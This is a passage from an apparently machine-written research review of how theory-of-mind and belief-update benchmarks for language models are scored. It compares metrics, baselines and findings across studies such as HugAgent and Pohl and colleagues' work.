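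GPT-5 showed no such gap. It passed only the question version in 62 tasks and only the action version in 74, so success at acting doesn't guarantee correct answers about beliefs either. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple sequence of events when planning, but has to follow whatever story the program generated when answering questions.

Researchers could help explain the failures in NCP-ExploreToM by asking the model, after its last action, what each character now believes. If the model answers that Olivia was fooled when she had seen the laptop move, it misjudged her belief. If it answers that she wasn't fooled, it failed to find a plan that worked.

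Yin and colleagues ran a similar test with 35 household tasks, asking models about people's beliefs after someone had carried an object to its destination. When models were given a route, every delivery succeeded, but none of the Qwen models then described Alice and Bob's beliefs fully correctly. Claude did so in 25 tasks after choosing the route itself and in none after following a supplied one, while Gemini was right every time. The supplied routes led people past different objects, and Claude often failed to infer what they had learned on the way.

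## How the choice of score changes the result

The same predictions can look good or bad depending on the score. In the invented example below, five people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 10, read new evidence and rate it again. Predictor A predicts no change for anyone, while predictor B predicts a one-point move for everyone.

| Person | Before | After (reference answer) | A predicts | B predicts |
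|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean squared error | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Exact accuracy | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy within 1 point | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy within 2 points | 60% | 80% |
| Right about whether the rating changed | 60% | 40% |
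| Right direction for the people who changed | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A has the lower MAE because it is exactly right about the three people who kept their rating. Predicting no change will often give the lowest MAE, because the median is the single prediction that minimizes average absolute error. If more than half of the people who start at 5 stay at 5, the median for that group is 5. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight, so B scores better than A, which missed person 4 by six points.

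Exact accuracy also favours A, and a wide enough tolerance favours B, which is never exactly right but is usually close. B also gets the direction right for both people who changed. This doesn't show that B understood the evidence, because all five of its predictions follow from the rule "move one point towards the middle of the scale", which can be applied without reading any evidence. People near the ends have little room to move outwards, so this rule will often get the direction right.

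### Different scores, different leaders

The same thing happens with real predictions. In HugAgent, Li and colleagues' test built on interviews about public policy, 54 people read hypotheticals, then re-rated both policies on healthcare, surveillance and zoning and the reasons behind their views. Models predict these new ratings. Li and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if it is within 2 points on a ten-point scale or 1 point on a five-point scale. The table shows six of the 15 systems they compared.

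| Model | Within tolerance | Exact | MAE | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 27.4% | 1.18 | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6% | 34.1% | 1.24 | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.1% | 33.1% | 1.17 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 35.7% | 1.27 | 78.7% |
| o3-mini | 64.5% | 31.8% | 1.22 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.6% | 25.4% | 1.35 | 83.3% |

A different system leads on each score, and Llama leads on none of them. But Llama comes first in Li and colleagues' overall ranking, which uses a combined score that also covers inferring people's existing beliefs. It stayed first in all 11 variations of the combined score that they tried, although the order of the other systems sometimes changed a lot.

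Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues recalculated the scores on random resamples of the participants, directional accuracy ranged from 59% to 81% for o3-mini and from 76% to 89% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of tolerance had a larger effect on some models. DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth when answers within the tolerance counted as correct, but fourteenth when only exact answers counted.

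The score also affects how useful a person's interview seems to be. GPT-4o's accuracy within the tolerance rose from 39.8% with only demographic details to 63.1% with the person's interview and survey answers, but its directional accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 82.3%. This may be because a model can guess the direction from the hypothetical without knowing much about the person. For example, if rents fall by 15%, most people who change their view of new housing will probably like it more.

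Whether larger models do better also depends on the score. Pohl and colleagues, who simulated people reading Reddit comments, tested a range of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Mean absolute error (MAE) generally fell as the models got larger. The mean signed difference, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, showed no such pattern. On this measure, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 122 billion parameters differed significantly from people, while those with 0.8, 9, 27 and 35 billion did not.

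Errors can cancel out between groups too. Participants who saw a statement in favour of universal basic income lowered their support by 0.43 points on average after reading the comments, and those who saw the opposite statement lowered it by 0.36. Gemini 3 Flash Preview predicted drops of 0.54 and 0.05. It overestimated the change in the first group and underestimated it in the second, so averaging across the groups makes its predictions look more accurate than they were.

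### Which scores can be compared across tests

The tests differ in where the reference answers come from and in what a perfect score would mean.

| Test | Source of reference answers | Answer format | Simple baseline | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Story template | Two options, scored in pairs | 25% for guessing, 0% for no change | 20 people on one question type |
| FANToM | Who heard which part of a conversation | Options, lists and yes/no, all of which must be right | Close to 0% for guessing | 11 students |
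| DToM-Track | Log of scheduled beliefs | Four options | 25% for guessing | None |
| OmniToM | Records written by Claude | List of beliefs | None | Human records for 21 stories |
| LaBToM's maze game | Average ratings by observers | Ratings | Simplified versions of the program | The same ratings |
| BayesBench | Bayes' rule, urgency labels and Reddit verdicts | Probabilities | Varies by task | Perfect agreement with the reference |
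| HugAgent | People's own reports | Ratings | Random guessing and the most common answer | 13 people's repeated answers |
| Pohl and colleagues' study | People's own reports | Ratings | None | None |

Accuracy is comparable only between tests with the same chance level and rule for giving credit. An F1 for a list of beliefs, a correlation with observers' ratings and an error on a rating scale have no common unit. Even two mean absolute errors on five-point scales may not be comparable. For example, Pohl and colleagues gave models the person's first rating, which makes a small error much easier to achieve.

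A partial solution is to measure how far a model gets from a baseline to a human reference:

rescaled score = (model − baseline) / (human reference − baseline)

In HugAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 76.0% of questions about existing beliefs right. Random guessing got 51.9%, and people repeating their own answers got 84.8%, so Claude covered 73% of the distance between those two scores. For updated beliefs, the same calculation gives 60%. If the baseline is always giving the most common answer instead of guessing randomly, the figures fall to 54% and 38%. Claude does worse on updated beliefs with either baseline, but its score depends heavily on which one is used.

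Rescaled scores from different tests are comparable only if they use the same kind of human reference. FANToM's reference comes from students who worked out what other people knew, whereas HugAgent's comes from participants who answered questions about themselves again 14 days later. Li and colleagues chose this method because outside readers would have added their own interpretations. Their figure therefore measures how consistent people are. It doesn't show how well a person could predict a stranger's answers from an interview, so it is unclear whether the models are worse than people at making such predictions.

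The safest comparisons are between question types with the same format within one test. In DToM-Track, for example, questions about beliefs before and after an update all have four options and use the same conversations, so the scoring doesn't explain the large gap between the results for the two types.

### Do models change beliefs too rarely or too often?

Li and colleagues conclude that models are "change-averse", meaning that they tend to predict that a person kept an earlier belief when the person actually changed it. Pohl and colleagues found instead that models predicted changes in people's ratings more often than people made them, though the predicted changes were usually smaller. The two papers disagree about how often models predict a change, not about how large the changes are.

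Part of the conflict may come from how Li and colleagues counted errors. Their evidence is that models predicted the direction of a change much better than they detected whether one had happened. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 88.9% for direction and 49.4% for detection. Predictor B, which predicts a change for everyone, shows the same pattern, with 100% and 40%. The detection score counts missed changes and false ones equally, and Li and colleagues don't report how many there were of each.

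The paper's directional accuracy score makes the problem harder to see. It weights detection at 0.3 and direction at 0.7, and it scores direction only where both the person and the prediction changed. B would get 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1, or 82%. A would get 18% if the missing direction score counts as zero.

The baseline that gives the most common answer has a directional accuracy of 17.9%. If that answer was "no change", this score comes entirely from detection, which implies that about 60% of the beliefs stayed the same (0.179 / 0.3). Always predicting "no change" would then have scored slightly higher on detection than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged between 57% and 59%.

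Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged whether a person's belief had changed in only 33% of healthcare cases. If 60% of people kept their healthcare beliefs too, then 40% changed them, so missed changes could account for at most 40 of the model's 67 percentage points of error. At least 27 points would have to come from predicting changes that didn't happen, which is strange for a model that avoids predicting change.

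This is only tentative evidence, because Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the baseline's directional accuracy. The baseline's MAE of 2.54 is also too high to be consistent with 58% of its predictions falling within the tolerance. The detection percentages appear to come from 92 items: 47 on healthcare, 24 on surveillance and 21 on zoning.

The studies' results may also differ because they use different kinds of evidence. A HugAgent hypothetical can require the participant to assume that universal healthcare saves their household $3,000 a year, whereas a Reddit comment is a stranger's opinion, which a reader can ignore. People may therefore change their beliefs more often in HugAgent, and a model that predicts changes at the same rate in both settings would appear to predict too few in HugAgent and too many on Reddit. But if 60% of the beliefs in HugAgent really stayed the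 same, its hypotheticals were not especially persuasive.

HugAgent's ten-point scale for policy support can also record small changes that would not show up on Pohl and colleagues' five-point scale. The finer scale should increase the number of recorded changes for both people and models, so it could explain the conflict only if people make more of these small changes than models do.

The starting point used to measure change may matter more. Pohl and colleagues measured each predicted change from the person's real first rating. Li and colleagues instead subtract a predicted earlier rating from the predicted new one, so an error in the earlier prediction can create or hide a change.

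Pohl and colleagues have the stronger evidence because their result comes from the full distribution of changes and holds for all three topics. Proma and colleagues found the same with factual claims. Pohl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which models that received advice moved towards it much more readily than people did. HugAgent might still be an exception, and counting the missed and false changes in its existing data would settle that.

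### Does a good score show theory of mind?

Even a well-chosen score doesn't show how a model got it. Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they are based on the assumption that a model will act on its correct predictions. The models in their rock, paper, scissors games did not.

Models can also play better than they predict. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly against opponents that always made the same move, but predicted that move correctly only 64% of the time. Scoring only its predictions would have underestimated how well it could play against these opponents.

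Scoring actions has its own problem, because a model can predict its opponent correctly and still play badly. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, it still earned 0.24 points per round less than perfect play. A simple learning program that wasn't told the move fell short by only 0.08. Llama had nothing left to infer, so its remaining errors must have come from choosing a response. The game therefore measures more than theory of mind, as do the household and scheduling tasks of Yin and colleagues.

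Newer models do better at such games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people against programs that adapt to their opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people. In a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5's payoffs did not differ significantly from people's.

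These results weaken the claim that models can't adapt to a partner, but they support the warning about consistency. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues had some models predict the employer's choice and then used the prediction to choose the best response. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance, so it evidently did not earn more by understanding the employer better. It may have earned more by becoming harder to predict, since groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more.

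Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a model can give the same answers as people without reaching them in the same way. They compare such a model to a program that multiplies by looking up products in a table. When the program gets a problem wrong, its developers can add that problem to the table, which raises its score without changing how it works.

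Much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind may come from what researchers count as evidence. Those who say models have it usually point to answers that match people's, while those who disagree usually point to failures on altered stories, which suggest that the models use a different method from people. Both groups can be right about what they observed.

One way to check an update test is to swap people's interviews. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o another participant's interview, its accuracy within the tolerance fell from 63% to 39%, about the same as with no interview. The model was therefore using information about the particular person, though this doesn't show that it reasoned as that person would.

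Hu and colleagues also warn that models can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as not realizing that people can see through transparent materials. They cite a 2024 study in which people also did worse on altered stories like the one about the transparent popcorn bag, although they still did much better than the models. Harder tests tend to add demands unrelated to theory of mind, so a low score on a hard test is not necessarily more informative than a high score on an easy one.

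Research on models' internals can address the question of method more directly. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave open models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is red". They copied small parts of a model's internal state from one example into another to see how the answer changed.

One part held a colour without marking whether it was Anna's belief or the truth, and replacing it changed answers to questions about either. Another part, active when the model reached the question, selected which of the two colours to report. Copying that second part from another example switched the answer between the believed and the real colour in the current example, without bringing in a colour from the other example. Steele and colleagues found this arrangement in three model families.

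This goes further than the work of Prakash and colleagues, whose basic stories involved no false beliefs. It is good evidence that models do more than match familiar stories when they answer such questions, because the sentences were designed so that copying the last colour or the only colour would fail. But the examples are very simple, and nobody in them weighs evidence or changes an opinion. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these internal states count as beliefs, and they didn't compare the mechanism with human reasoning.

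How much it matters how a model reaches its answers depends on the purpose. Riemer and colleagues think that whether a model contains an explicit theory of other minds matters little in practice, as long as it adapts to them. They also accept that good predictions are enough when people only want information and will make the decisions themselves. Hu and colleagues want to understand the ability scientifically, so their main question is how the model reaches its answers. Accurate predictions may be enough for someone simulating a survey, but only for the population and topics in the test. If the model got those answers right by a shortcut, there is no particular reason to expect it to be right elsewhere.

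### What a test of belief updates should report

Most of the uncertainties above come from missing numbers that researchers could calculate from data they already have. A well-reported test would include:

- A table of reported against predicted changes (up, down or none), which separates missed changes from false ones.
- The no-change baseline on every score, and a baseline that moves everyone one step towards the middle. A model that can't beat both has not shown that it used the evidence.
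- MAE and exact accuracy alongside any tolerance, with separate results for people who changed and people who didn't.
- Results with both the person's real first rating and the model's own guess of it.
- A control group that gives its rating twice without seeing new evidence. This shows how much of the measured change is noise, which HugAgent's repeat of the same questions after two weeks does only in part.
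- The scores of people who try to predict the same answers from the same information. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming that people would be nearly perfect.
- Margins of error calculated by resampling participants, since several answers from one person are not independent.
- Controls for other sources of failure, such as a question about whether the model understood the evidence, and a prompt that treats keeping the old rating as a normal response.
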